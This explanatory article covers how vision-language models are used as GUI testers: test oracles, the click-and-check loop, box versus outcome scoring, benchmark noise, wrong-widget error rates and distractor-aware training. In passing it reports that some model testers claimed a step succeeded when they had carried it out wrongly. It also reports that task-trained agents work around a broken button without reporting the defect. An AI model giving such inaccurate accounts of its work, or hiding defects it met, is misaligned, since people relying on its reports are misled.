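# Vision-language models as GUI testers: how often they misidentify widgets and how to measure it

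## What a screenshot-reading GUI tester does and what can go wrong

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the part of a program that people see and operate. In GUI testing, a person or an automated tool clicks and types as a user would, then checks whether the screen shows what it should. In the last few years, researchers and companies have begun to give this work to vision-language models, which take in images along with text. Such a model can look at a screenshot, decide where to click and judge the result. It can also click the wrong button and, as a result, report a nonexistent bug or pass broken software.

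A widget is anything on the screen that a user can see or operate, such as a button, checkbox, menu or text field. For example, a settings page might have a drop-down list for the time zone above two adjacent buttons, "Save" and "Save as template". "Save" stores the user's settings, while "Save as template" stores a copy for use on other accounts and leaves the user's own settings unchanged.

### Tests and oracles

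A written test is a list of actions and expected results, which *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025) describes as a two-column table. In the paper's nine-step example, the tester logs in to a classified-ads site, searches for a camera, comments on a listing, checks that the comment appears and deletes it. If the tester cannot perform an action or confirm a result, the step fails, and so does the whole test. A test for the settings page could be shorter: choose Lisbon as the time zone, click "Save", expect the notice "Settings saved", reload the page, and expect Lisbon to still be selected.

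The right-hand column is the hard part, because a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. William Howden wrote in 1981 that testing needs some external mechanism for checking output, which he called the test oracle (the passage is reproduced on DevelopSense, a site about software testing). He said the oracle might be a table, a hand calculation or an informal description of the design. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to decide whether the behaviour is correct.

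General experience with software does not solve the problem, because correct behaviour differs from one application to the next. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GUITestScape*, describe a feedback form that returns the user to the home screen after submission, which is intended in one app but a defect in another, where the user should stay on the editable page. They wrote correctness criteria for each app in their benchmark, drawing on developers' own bug reports. Each criterion consists of a precondition, an interaction and the visible evidence to look for. For the "Save" button, these would be a changed setting, a click, and then the notice plus the new value after a reload. A model that judges the page without such criteria must supply its own, which may be wrong.

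### Three ways to drive an interface

The simplest automatic testers act at random. Monkey, a tool for Android apps, sends a pseudo-random stream of clicks, touches, gestures and system events to a phone or emulator, according to its Android Developers documentation. It needs no knowledge of the app. But random testers recognise only crashes, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUITAR-Bench*, a benchmark of web apps with deliberately inserted bugs. Monkey could press "Save" repeatedly without detecting that the time zone reverts each time.

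Scripts are far more precise. A browser holds each web page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), and many systems also expose an accessibility tree, a similar structure meant for screen readers. A script finds widgets by their names or positions in one of these trees. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) shows the same test in plain language and as a script. Where the plain version has "Click on European University", the script follows a path from the top of the page through several nested containers to the fifth item of a navigation list. If a developer adds a menu entry above that item, the path leads to the wrong link and the team has to repair the script, even though the website still works. Scripts also check only the conditions written into them, so one that confirms a "Save" button is in the DOM can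 pass while a banner covers the button on the screen.

The third approach gives a model the screen itself. In its purest form, the model receives a screenshot and returns an action with pixel coordinates. Wang and colleagues ran all their testers this way, without the DOM or the accessibility tree, because a tester cannot count on having them. *GUI Testing Arena* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about closed-source apps. Many model-driven testers are hybrids. The simpler of the two that Chevrot and colleagues built receives a screenshot and a multiple-choice list of elements from the DOM, and answers with a letter. The difference matters when comparing error rates, because a tester that picks from a list can pick the wrong element but cannot miss the right one by a few pixels.

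Teams want a tester that reads the screen partly to reduce test maintenance. They can give the model plain-language instructions written for human testers almost unchanged, and "click Save" still works after a redesign that would break a path through the DOM. Using a language model to write scripts faster does not reduce this maintenance because, as Chevrot and colleagues observe, the generated code still fits only one version of the application. InfoQ's *The AI Productivity Paradox in Test Automation* similarly argues that AI built on brittle, DOM-centred automation produces more brittleness.

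The other reason is that there are more interfaces to test, because coding models now produce working ones quickly and cheaply. Wang and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing software to checking it. Many defects in these interfaces appear only when someone uses the software, so tests of the code alone will not find them.

### One cycle of the tester

A model tester works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies screenshots and carries out the model's actions until the test ends. Suppose the tester has already selected Lisbon and is next told to click "Save".

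1. The harness takes a screenshot. If it does so too early, the buttons may be missing or grey and the model judges an unfinished page. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUITester*, saw agents report pages as defective that merely took six or seven seconds to load.
2. The model chooses a widget. Two buttons begin with the word "Save", and a model that settles on "Save as template" has made a wrong-widget error. The button it chose by mistake is a distractor.
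3. The model turns its choice into coordinates, a step called grounding. It may have settled on the right button and still put the point on the neighbouring one, or on the empty strip between them, where a click does nothing.
4. The harness performs the action. The model may have asked for the wrong kind of action, such as a scroll instead of a click. Or the harness may not offer the right one: Gao and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that no existing GUI agent could zoom in on a stock chart, which puts any defect behind that gesture out of reach.
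5. The harness takes a new screenshot. Too soon, and it shows the page before the response. Too late, and the "Settings saved" notice has already faded. Longer waits also slow the testing down, and some real defects flash by in milliseconds.
6. The model gives a verdict. It may overlook that the notice never came, or accept "Template saved" as near enough. It may expect something that the application never promised. Gao and colleagues warn that their own checking model can reject a valid route through a sports app because it does not know how the fighting league UFC relates to mixed martial arts. And it may make an attribution error, blaming the application for its own slip or itself for a fault in the application.

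A mistake in the middle of the loop often shows up only at the end. Salva and Taguelmimt found that some models reported a navigation step as successful when they had carried it out wrongly, and a later check then failed because the tester was on the wrong page. Before each action, their harness checks that the page contains the elements required for it. Afterwards, it checks that the page has visibly changed and that the agent reports success. If either check fails, the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "fail". This is a sensible guard against clicks that land on nothing, but it would not catch a click on "Save as template" instead of "Save", because the "Save" button was there beforehand, the page changes afterwards, and the model, having mistaken one button for the other, reports success.

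### Completing a task, running a test, exploring

Models meet interfaces in three quite different settings, and a good score in one is weak evidence about the others.

Most benchmarks for GUI agents measure whether the model completes a task, such as "set my time zone to Lisbon", in software assumed to work. If the "Save" button does nothing, a good assistant tries again or looks for another way to finish the task. Gao and colleagues argue that this is the wrong habit for a tester, because agents optimised for task success treat a broken button as an obstacle to get around and don't report the defect.

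Executing a written test is stricter than performing an ordinary task. Chevrot and colleagues note that the tester must also follow the steps in order and check the expected results along the way. Reaching the right final state by another route is therefore a mistake. The test includes the oracle, so the model has to interpret it but not invent it.

In open exploration, the model gets a running application, a general instruction to look for defects and, usually, a limit on the number of actions. It has to decide what to try, what should happen, and whether it did. For example, it must work out for itself that "Save as template" should leave the user's own settings unchanged. Wang and colleagues study this setting without further guidance. Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give their agents navigation tasks that lead towards a defect without naming it. All three describe the work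 as exploration or traversal, so it is worth checking how much guidance the model had.

### Five classes of defect

Zhao and colleagues sorted GUI defects into nine kinds of display defect and four kinds of interaction defect. Later benchmarks have condensed the list to five classes. Two are display defects, which a tester can see on the screen. The other three are interaction defects, which a tester can find only by comparing an action with the application's response. The published examples below are from Wang and colleagues.

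| Class | What is wrong | Published example | On the settings page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rendering | Text or images appear garbled, broken or wrong | A tab shows "undefined" where the count should be 0 | The "Save" button reads "undefined" |
| Element layout | Elements overlap, sit out of line or have the wrong size | A text field is too narrow to show its contents | "Save as template" covers half of "Save" |
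| Operation with no response | An action has no visible effect | Clicking a "back" icon does nothing | Clicking "Save" does nothing |
| Unexpected task result | The action works, but the outcome is wrong | After a new reply, the counter shows one reply instead of two | The notice appears, but the old time zone returns after a reload |
| Navigation logic error | An action leads to the wrong place | Clicking one contact opens another person's conversation | "Save" opens the billing page |

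The boundaries between defect categories are not sharp. Zhao and colleagues list a missing save button as a layout defect, under "UI element missing". Chen and colleagues define element layout through spatial organisation and mention overlap and misalignment, so a missing button fits their definition less well.

The tester's own misclicks can also look like interaction bugs. A click on the strip between the buttons does nothing, so it looks like an operation with no response. If the tester clicks "Save as template" by mistake, the old time zone is still there after a reload, which looks like an unexpected task result.

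### Counting the errors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team runs 100 tests and 20 of them should fail because the software is broken.

| Tester's verdict | Software broken | Software correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 16 bugs caught | 12 false alarms |
| Pass | 4 missed bugs | 68 correct passes |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly failing tests that the tester marks as failing, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly passing tests that it marks as passing, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Precision is the share of failing verdicts that are correct, here 16 of 28, or 57%. Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 67% here. Accuracy is 84%, but a tester that passed every test would score 80%.

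Precision depends heavily on how common bugs are. If only 20 of 1,000 tests should fail, the same tester, with the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 16 bugs and raises 147 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 10%.

Specificity has no clear meaning in open exploration, because nobody can count all the correct behaviours that the tester left unreported. Gao and colleagues therefore use recall, precision and F1. Precision can still be underestimated, because a report that matches none of the seeded defects may describe a real bug that was already in the application.

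Papers also differ in what they call "positive". The definitions above treat a failing test as the positive case, and so do Chevrot and colleagues. Salva and Taguelmimt call an assertion positive when they expect it to pass. With the labels swapped, the tester in the table has a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 80% and a precision of 94% instead of 57%, even though its verdicts are the same. Chevrot and colleagues' abstract gives their better tester "up to a promising 94% specificity", but their conclusion gives 94% as its sensitivity. Their results with the model GPT-4o support the conclusion's version, with a sensitivity of 0.94 on one application and no specificity above 0.62. Zhao and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting recall separately for defective and normal examples.

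## Deciding whether a click hit the right widget

Measuring how often a tester clicks the wrong widget requires a rule for marking each click right or wrong. Nearly all published grounding scores come from box scoring, in which an annotator draws a rectangle around the intended widget and a click is correct if it lands inside. Box scoring takes little effort and is repeatable, but it marks some good clicks as errors.

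### The box rule and its history

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScreenSpot, the benchmark that established the task in its present form. Four annotators captured phone, desktop and web interfaces, drew boxes around the clickable regions of frequently used elements, and wrote an instruction for each. ScreenSpot contains over 600 screenshots and more than 1,200 instructions. A model's score is the share of instructions for which its click falls inside the box.

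Formally, let the box run from x₁ to x₂ across the screen and from y₁ to y₂ down it. A click at (x, y) is correct when

x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂.

Papers differ in what they count as a hit. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows one click per instruction and counts the box's boundary as inside. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, lets a model offer several points and counts a hit if any of them falls in the box. Some datasets record only where a person clicked, with no box. For those, *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accepts any click whose distance from the recorded one is within 14% of the screen's width. On a screen 1,280 pixels wide, that is 179 pixels, enough to accept a click on "Save as template" in place of "Save".

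While studying their models' mistakes, Wu and colleagues found that errors in ScreenSpot caused some of them. Some instructions contained misspellings or named elements that were not on the screen, and others had several valid answers, but the annotators had recorded only one. Some questions were near-duplicates, and some bounding boxes were in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues changed 144 of the 1,272 examples (11.3%) and released the corrected benchmark as ScreenSpot-v2.

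Some annotations are still wrong. In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) judged 10.8% of the ScreenSpot-v2 annotations inaccurate in a blind check, mostly because the box was much too large or too small. They found 4.6% inaccurate in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), a harder benchmark of professional software, and 2.6% in their own benchmark, which they had an interest in presenting favorably. Annotators can fix such errors by redrawing the box. For ScreenSpot-Pro, at least two annotators reviewed each example, trimmed the box to the interactive region and reworded ambiguous instructions so that each had a single target. But even a perfect box surrounds only one element, and the interface may offer the same action elsewhere.

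### Scoring a click by its outcome

Suppose the settings page has "Save" buttons at the top and bottom that submit the same form, and the annotator has boxed only the bottom one. A model that clicks the top button saves the user's time zone but scores zero. Labels cause the same problem, because on many web forms clicking the text beside a checkbox ticks the box. Wang and Huang include a click on a radio button's label among the failures they show for their own model. They count it as a miss, but note that one cannot tell from a static screenshot whether the interface would have accepted it.

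Box scoring can also count a click that misses the widget as correct. If an annotator boxes a whole table row in which only the name is a link, a click on the blank part of the row scores as correct even though it does nothing.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, propose judging a click by what it does. Let s be the state of the interface, p a point on the screen, and o(s, p) the outcome of clicking p in that state. The target's outcome, o_b, is the most frequent outcome among the points inside the annotated box b, leaving out points where nothing happens. If two outcomes tie, the centre of the box decides. A click is then correct when

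o(s, p) = o_b.

The points that satisfy this equation form a region E(s, b). Box scoring treats the box as if it were this region, so it rejects good clicks that land outside the box and accepts clicks inside the box that do nothing or do something else.

### Executing a click without changing the server

Outcome scoring requires performing the click, and a thousand trial clicks on a live site could delete projects and place orders. So Yuan and colleagues built a probe that clicks each point in a real browser and blocks the consequences.

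1. The probe moves the pointer to the point, waits 120 milliseconds and records the page. Tooltips and other hover effects then appear in the records from both before and after the click, so they cancel out.
2. It clicks.
3. If the click would load another page or send the server anything other than a GET request (the kind browsers use to fetch content), the probe notes the request and aborts it. The server's data stays as it was.
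4. It waits at least 250 milliseconds, then up to 1.5 seconds more for any requests that the click set off, and records the page again.
5. It assigns the click a fingerprint, taking the first of these that applies: a page load, a new window, a request that could change data, a dialog, a visible change on the page, or no effect. For a page load, the fingerprint contains the request method, the address without session tokens, and the names of any submitted form fields. Placing the cursor in a text field counts as a visible change.
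6. If the click had any effect, the probe reloads the page before trying the next point.

The probe first monitors the idle page and excludes clocks and other elements that change by themselves, since those changes would look like outcomes of a click. When it retried a random tenth of the points after a fresh page load, the outcome matched the first one 97.9% of the time on one application and 99.8% on the other.

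Different actions can have the same fingerprint. Yuan and colleagues checked 30 of the cases in which the probe's result disagreed with the box, and the probe was wrong in two. In one, the "Delete" links of three different labels all opened the same confirmation dialog, so the probe treated them as equivalent, even though confirming would delete a different label in each case. The probe could also confuse "Save" with "Save as template" if they submit the same form to the same address and differ only in a value they send, because the fingerprint includes the names of the form fields but not their values. Anyone adapting the probe for testing should record the values too.

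### Results on two live applications

Yuan and colleagues ran the probe on Gitea, a site for hosting code, and on a shop built with the e-commerce software Django Oscar. The probe clicked nine points inside each interactive element, one point just beyond each edge, and a coarse grid of points over the whole page. It made about 1,000 clicks per page on Gitea and 700 on Oscar. They set aside elements where no click had any effect and called the rest live targets. They counted a live target as mismatched with its box if another element had the same outcome, if at least a tenth of the box did nothing, or if clicks just outside the box still worked.

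The area where a click worked did not match the target's box for 17.7% of 4,970 live targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar. Most mismatches occurred because another element did the same thing, which was the case for 15.1% of targets on Gitea and 27.5% on Oscar. In Gitea's list of code changes, for example, a change's identifier and description open the same page. In Oscar's shop, a product's picture and title also share a destination. Dead areas were much rarer, affecting 2.6% of Gitea's targets.

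These figures describe the interfaces. To measure how often models click on the equivalents, Yuan and colleagues gave three models instructions such as "Click the link '1.25.0'" and executed every answer. The "7B" and "8B" in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Application | Model | Box accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Rejected clicks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
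| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| Oscar | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| Oscar | GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
| Oscar | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

Of the clicks that the box rule rejected, about one in five on Gitea and about one in three on Oscar had the intended outcome. Accuracy rose by roughly two points in every row.

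The two-point gain may be an underestimate. The 130 clicks rescued for UI-Venus on Gitea are 3.6% of its 3,586 items, but its score rose by only 2.0 points because some clicks inside the box failed to reproduce the target's outcome. Clicks on the exact centre of the box failed about as often (1.9% of the time), which suggests that page drift between runs caused these failures, rather than model errors. Without that drift, the gain would be between three and four points.

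The gain came mostly from instructions that matched more than one element. On Gitea, 193 instructions matched several elements that all did the same thing. Box accuracy on these was between 28% and 35%, and outcome accuracy was between 91% and 100%. Another 301 instructions matched several elements that did different things, and the models scored around 30% to 35% on these under either rule. Those errors still count under outcome scoring, though even a perfect model would have little information for choosing the right link if told to click "Delete" on a page with three "Delete" links.

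Instructions that quote a widget's text could favour this result, since every copy of the text fits equally well. Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions as tasks, so that "Click the link '1.25.0'" became "Go to the admin configuration page". About a tenth of the rewrites were unfit, judging by a sample of 100. Box accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, but the share of rejected clicks that were right did not fall much, at 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar. The effect therefore does not depend on quoting the text on these two web applications, though other kinds of software may behave differently.

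### The audit of ScreenSpot-v2

Public benchmarks mostly consist of screenshots, so testers can't carry out a click to see what it does. For ScreenSpot-v2, Yuan and colleagues had people judge the outcome instead. From 11 models, they collected the clicks that missed the target's box, merged those that landed in almost the same place, and drew a random sample of 360. For each click, the judge saw the instruction, the screenshot, the box and the click, but not the model's name. The judge then decided whether the click had hit a part of the target outside its box, a different control with the same function, or something with another function. The judge could also answer that the screenshot did not show enough to tell.

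| Screenshots | Clicks judged | On the target, outside its box | On an equivalent control | Wrong | Undecided | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 145 | 8 | 12 | 119 | 6 | 14.4% |
| Mobile | 104 | 1 | 0 | 97 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Desktop | 111 | 0 | 1 | 105 | 5 | 0.9% |
| All | 360 | 9 | 13 | 321 | 17 | 6.4% |

The last column leaves out the undecided clicks. Counting them all as wrong gives 6.1% overall, and counting them all as right gives 10.8%. Two independent reviewers judged 60 of the clicks and agreed with each other on 98% of them.

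Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap between web and native software to how developers build them. Web pages often attach one action to several elements, such as a logo and the title next to it, while a native button usually has a single area that responds. If that is right, testers can rely on box scoring with little loss for a phone app, but not for a web shop.

The share of rejected clicks that were right was also higher for better models. It was 20.6% among clicks from the three 7–8B models, against 2.9% where only smaller models had clicked. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, so equivalent clicks make up more of their rejected clicks. The sample is small, and the 95% interval around the 20.6% runs from 12.7% to 31.6%.

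*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar overall figure by having a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, review 500 clicks that had landed on an element other than the target. The model judged the annotated target to be the only right answer in 94% of cases, which leaves at most 6% for valid alternatives and faulty labels combined. This supports the human audit, but only loosely, because *ConClick* sampled different datasets and left out clicks on the background. The model also judged which element fitted the instruction without seeing what clicking either one did.

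A saved web page is not much better than a screenshot for identifying equivalent widgets. The benchmark Mind2Web keeps the code of real web pages, but its released version omits the addresses that links lead to. Yuan and colleagues could therefore detect only equivalents that involve labels, which they found in 1.3% of steps. They could not detect duplicate links, the most common kind of equivalent on Gitea.

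### Noise, bias and a one-point lead

An undercount of a point or two matters because competing models often differ by about that much. Yuan and colleagues collected 29 recent papers that report ScreenSpot-v2 scores, with 58 comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier one of the same size. The median gap was 1.15 points. Chance alone can produce a gap that large in two ways.

A model's score depends partly on random choices made during training, which are determined by a number called the seed. When Yuan and colleagues trained a 3B model with the same recipe and three different seeds, its score varied by up to 2.6 points. A new training method did significantly better than the old one with one seed (p = 0.03) and significantly worse with another (p = 0.02). A significance test on a single run is therefore weak evidence about the method. None of the 29 papers reported how much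 their ScreenSpot-v2 scores varied between runs. This variation matters less to a team choosing between finished models, because it can test those models directly.

The choice of test items adds noise to every model's score. A different set of 1,272 items would have given somewhat different scores from those on ScreenSpot-v2. Comparing two models on the same items, called a paired comparison, reduces this noise but does not remove it. For the three 7–8B models, the uncertainty in the difference between two scores was still about 1.4 points either way. GTA1's 0.31-point lead over Qwen3-VL is therefore too small to show which is better, but UI-Venus is clearly ahead of both, by about three points.

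More seeds and more items shrink both kinds of noise. They do nothing about the bias of box scoring, which undercounts correct clicks every time. To estimate its size for a given model, Yuan and colleagues multiply the model's error rate by the share of its rejected clicks that the audit found to be right. GTA1 had a box accuracy of 93.40%, and 8 of its 30 decided clicks were right, so its corrected accuracy is

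93.40 + 6.60 × 8/30 = 95.16%.

The correction ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points across the 11 models, so it affected comparisons between them. UI-Venus gained only 0.5 points, and its lead over GTA1 shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Three pairs of closely matched models changed places, although the audit is too small to show which model in each pair is ahead. The correction can only raise scores, because a screenshot can't show that a click inside the box would have done nothing. Results from the live applications suggest that such clicks are rare for these models.

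### Why a tester needs both scores

Yuan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report box and outcome accuracy side by side, so that readers can see how much of a model's lead depends on which of several equivalent elements it clicks.

In the earlier example of a settings page with two "Save" buttons, a test is meant to check the bottom one, which a developer has just broken. The tester clicks the top one, sees "Settings saved", reloads, finds Lisbon still selected and passes the test. That click would have been fine for a user, but it didn't test the bottom button, so the pass hid a real bug. The click was a wrong-widget error even though it saved the right setting.

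A model could often click the wrong element and still reach the right outcome. Yuan and colleagues tested the models they trained on 96 Gitea instructions that each matched several elements with the same outcome. Every model reached the right outcome on all 96, but clicked the annotated element only 27% to 29% of the time. With such a model, if a test step identifies a button only by text that other buttons share, which button gets tested is largely a matter of chance.

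A whole step can also have more than one valid action. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) found in *MobiBench* that ordinary phone tasks had an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step, and calculated that marking only one as correct can understate an agent's ability by up to 16 points. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *GUI-Libra*: training that accepts only one action penalises models for other valid choices. Both are right about assistants, but a tester running a written test has to follow its steps, even when another action would also work.

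Recording both scores separates the cases:

| | Same outcome as the target | Different outcome, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the box** | The tester exercised the widget | The click hit a dead or misdrawn part of the box |
| **Outside the box** | The tester hit the widget beyond its box, or an equivalent one | The tester hit the wrong widget or the background |

The lower left cell still mixes clicks on the target, which a test needs to accept, with clicks on another control, which it needs to flag. Of the 22 rejected clicks that the ScreenSpot-v2 audit found to be right, nine had hit the target itself and 13 had hit another control. On a web application, the harness can distinguish the two by logging which element received the click.

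The target's outcome should come from a clean build, one without the seeded defects. If the target "Save" button does nothing in the version under test, there is no outcome to compare with, and the probe would set the button aside as dead. If a defect makes it open the billing page, outcome scoring would treat the billing page as the correct result and mark a click on the working "Save" button at the top as an error.

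## How often models choose the wrong widget, and which ones they confuse

The same model's accuracy can vary widely with the software it is tested on. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B hits 93% of the targets in ScreenSpot-v2 but only 55% of those in ScreenSpot-Pro. These figures and the other grounding scores below use box scoring, so a few of the errors are clicks that would have worked.

### Current scores

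| Benchmark | Contents | Accuracy of open 7–8B models |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens | 93–96% |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | 3,594 instructions for Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS, Android and the web | 70–84% |
| OSWorld-G | 564 desktop examples that test text matching, element recognition, layout and precise manipulation | 41–65% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 instructions for high-resolution screens from 23 professional applications | 44–55% |
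| UI-Vision | Desktop software, 5,479 examples in the error study below | No comparable score |

The first range covers the three models of this size that Yuan and colleagues audited. The other three ranges cover nine models that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves. For OSWorld-G, they used only the 510 examples that have a target, leaving out those where the right answer is to refuse. They published no table of scores for UI-Vision, because some of its data is in the collection they used for training.

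The large commercial models score much higher. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools. OpenAI reported each model's highest score at any effort setting, and the Claude score is for Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

Progress has been fast. In November 2025, Google's own comparison put Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 36.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 11.4% and GPT-5.1 at 3.5%, as transcribed by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. Google has released several models since, including Gemini 4 Argon, listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so 72.7% is no guide to its current models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives no grounding score, but reports 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark that measures computer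 use by whole tasks.

### Where the wrong clicks land

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a click on the wrong widget, such as a "Delete" button, from a click on an empty margin. To separate these errors, Zhang and colleagues ran ten open 7–8B models on five datasets: the four benchmarks in the table other than ScreenSpot-v2, and 5,000 examples held out from the training collection Click100K. The models made 161,640 predictions in total.

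OmniParser-v2, a program that finds text and icons in screenshots, supplied the positions of the other elements. A miss inside one of these counted as an element error, and any other miss as a background error. Zhang and colleagues also drew a rectangle around each target, three times its width and three times its height, and called misses inside it near and the rest far. On the settings page, a click meant for "Save" could go wrong in four ways:

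| | On another element | On the background |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | "Save as template", the next button | The strip between the two buttons |
| **Far** | "Log out", at the top of the page | The empty margin |

Whether an error counts as far depends on the target's size. For an icon 20 pixels wide, the rectangle extends only 20 pixels beyond each side, so an error just two icons away in a toolbar may count as far.

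Averaged over the ten models, 74% to 88% of misses landed on another element, depending on the dataset. The share was above 63% for every model on every dataset, and far-element errors were always the largest group. Crowded screens do not explain these high shares, because if the misses had fallen at random outside the target, the median model would have hit another element only 23% to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset.

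Although most misses were far from the target, they were densest close to it. Let *e* be the share of misses that fall inside the rectangle and *a* the share of the screen that it covers. The ratio of near to far density is

R = (e / a) ÷ ((1 − e) / (1 − a)).

As an invented example, if the rectangle covered 1% of the screen and contained 10% of the misses, R would be 11. Zhang and colleagues calculated R for every model and dataset with rectangles of four sizes. All 200 values were above 1, and the lowest was 2.7. A widget beside the target is therefore especially likely to be clicked by mistake, but the many widgets elsewhere on the screen together receive more of the wrong clicks.

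These figures rely on automatic labels. Two annotators reviewed 100 clicks labelled as hitting a non-target and confirmed 92. OmniParser also marks plain text, which often does nothing when clicked, so the share of misses that set off a different action must be lower than 74–88%, though the study does not measure by how much.

Clicking the wrong widget is usually worse for a tester than clicking the background. A background click tends to leave the screen unchanged, so a harness can detect the miss and repeat the step. A click on another widget may submit a form or open another page, and the test then continues from the wrong state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks "Pay now" on an invoice instead of "Review details".

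A more accurate model does not necessarily make fewer of these errors. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B is more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% against 49.7%), yet it clicks on wrong elements more often (38.2% of all predictions against 33.0%), because more of UI-TARS's misses land on the background. Across nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and wrong-element clicks was −0.12 on ScreenSpot-Pro, but its absolute value was above 0.8 on MMBench-GUI L2 and OSWorld-G.

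### Distractors that several models share

Different models often choose the same wrong widget. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two of the ten models got wrong, depending on the dataset, two or more models clicked the same distractor. This is a fairly weak test of agreement, since up to ten models could supply the two matching clicks. By a stricter measure, five or more models clicked the same distractor in 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five got wrong.

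A second model of this kind is therefore a weak check on the first. If both click "Save as template", the button may just be easy to mistake for the right one. The benchmark's label may also be wrong, which is why Zhang and colleagues had a third model review such cases before training on them.

Their study sorts distractors by position, not by kind, so it doesn't show whether models confuse similar labels more often than similar icons. In a set of examples that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, the model's internal attention scores did not consistently favour the target over the distractor. At least in those cases, the errors seem to have come from uncertainty about which widget was correct, rather than from misplaced clicks after the model had selected the right one.

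### Training against distractors and looking again

Ordinary grounding training gives a model the coordinates of the correct element but no information about the wrong elements it is likely to click. *ConClick* adds these distractors to the training data. Zhang and colleagues ran two models, GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B, on examples from Click100K and kept those where both clicked the same wrong element. They then kept only the examples where Gemini 3.5 Flash confirmed that the label was right and the shared choice was wrong, which left 4,292 pairs of target and distractor. The researchers added the same number of ordinary examples.

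During training, the model's attention to each small patch of the screenshot yields a patch score s_i. The score of a region b containing N patches is

S(b) = log [ (1/N) Σ exp(s_i) ].

Two penalties then push the target's score above its rivals' scores. The first compares the target with the recorded distractor and up to three other high-scoring regions:

L_list = −log [ exp S(target) / Σ exp S(b) ].

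The second compares it with the recorded distractor alone, and asks for a margin m of 0.3:

L_pair = log [ 1 + exp(m + S(distractor) − S(target)) ].

The second penalty is 0.85 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.17 when the target's score leads by 2. Meanwhile, the model continues to learn coordinates in the usual way.

*ConClick* raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.71% to 66.03%. A further procedure, ReClick, took it to 72.36% without more training, by making the model look again:

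1. The model makes a first click on the full screenshot.
2. ReClick divides the screenshot into four overlapping regions and uses the attention scores to pick the two most likely to contain a rival. It adds a third region centred on the first click.
3. It enlarges all three to twice their size, and the model makes one click in each.
4. It rates the four candidate clicks by how probable the model finds each one in the other views and by how close it lies to the other candidates. The candidate with the best combined rating wins.

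Nearly all of ReClick's gain comes from looking at the two regions with likely rivals. Without them, accuracy was 66.29%. ReClick also helped models not trained with *ConClick*, raising GTA1-7B's accuracy from 55.34% to 65.21%. It requires up to four passes over an image for each click.

The headline gain overstates the effect on wrong-widget errors, as the full results on ScreenSpot-Pro show:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | On another element | On the background, or no usable click |
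|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary training, random examples | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| Ordinary training, *ConClick*'s examples | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.3% |
| *ConClick* | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
| *ConClick* with ReClick | 72.4% | 25.9% | 1.8% |

Nearly half of *ConClick*'s 11.3-point gain also appeared after ordinary training on the same number of random examples. Some of this portion may come from using a different prompt and coordinate format from the released model's. Although the method targets distractors, only 3.5 of the 11.3 points came from fewer clicks on other elements. With ReClick, those clicks fell by about a quarter overall, but they make up 94% of the remaining misses, up from 75%.

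Other models gained less from the contrastive part. Compared with ordinary training on random examples, the full method added 6.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro for Qwen3-VL-8B, 2.4 for the larger Qwen3-VL-30B and 1.1 for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Platform, type of software and kind of target

Phones are easier than desktops. MMBench-GUI L2 has basic and advanced instructions for each platform, and Qwen3-VL-8B as released scored as follows:

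| Platform | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| iOS | 96.8% | 86.4% |
| Android | 96.6% | 86.2% |
| Web | 96.5% | 80.2% |
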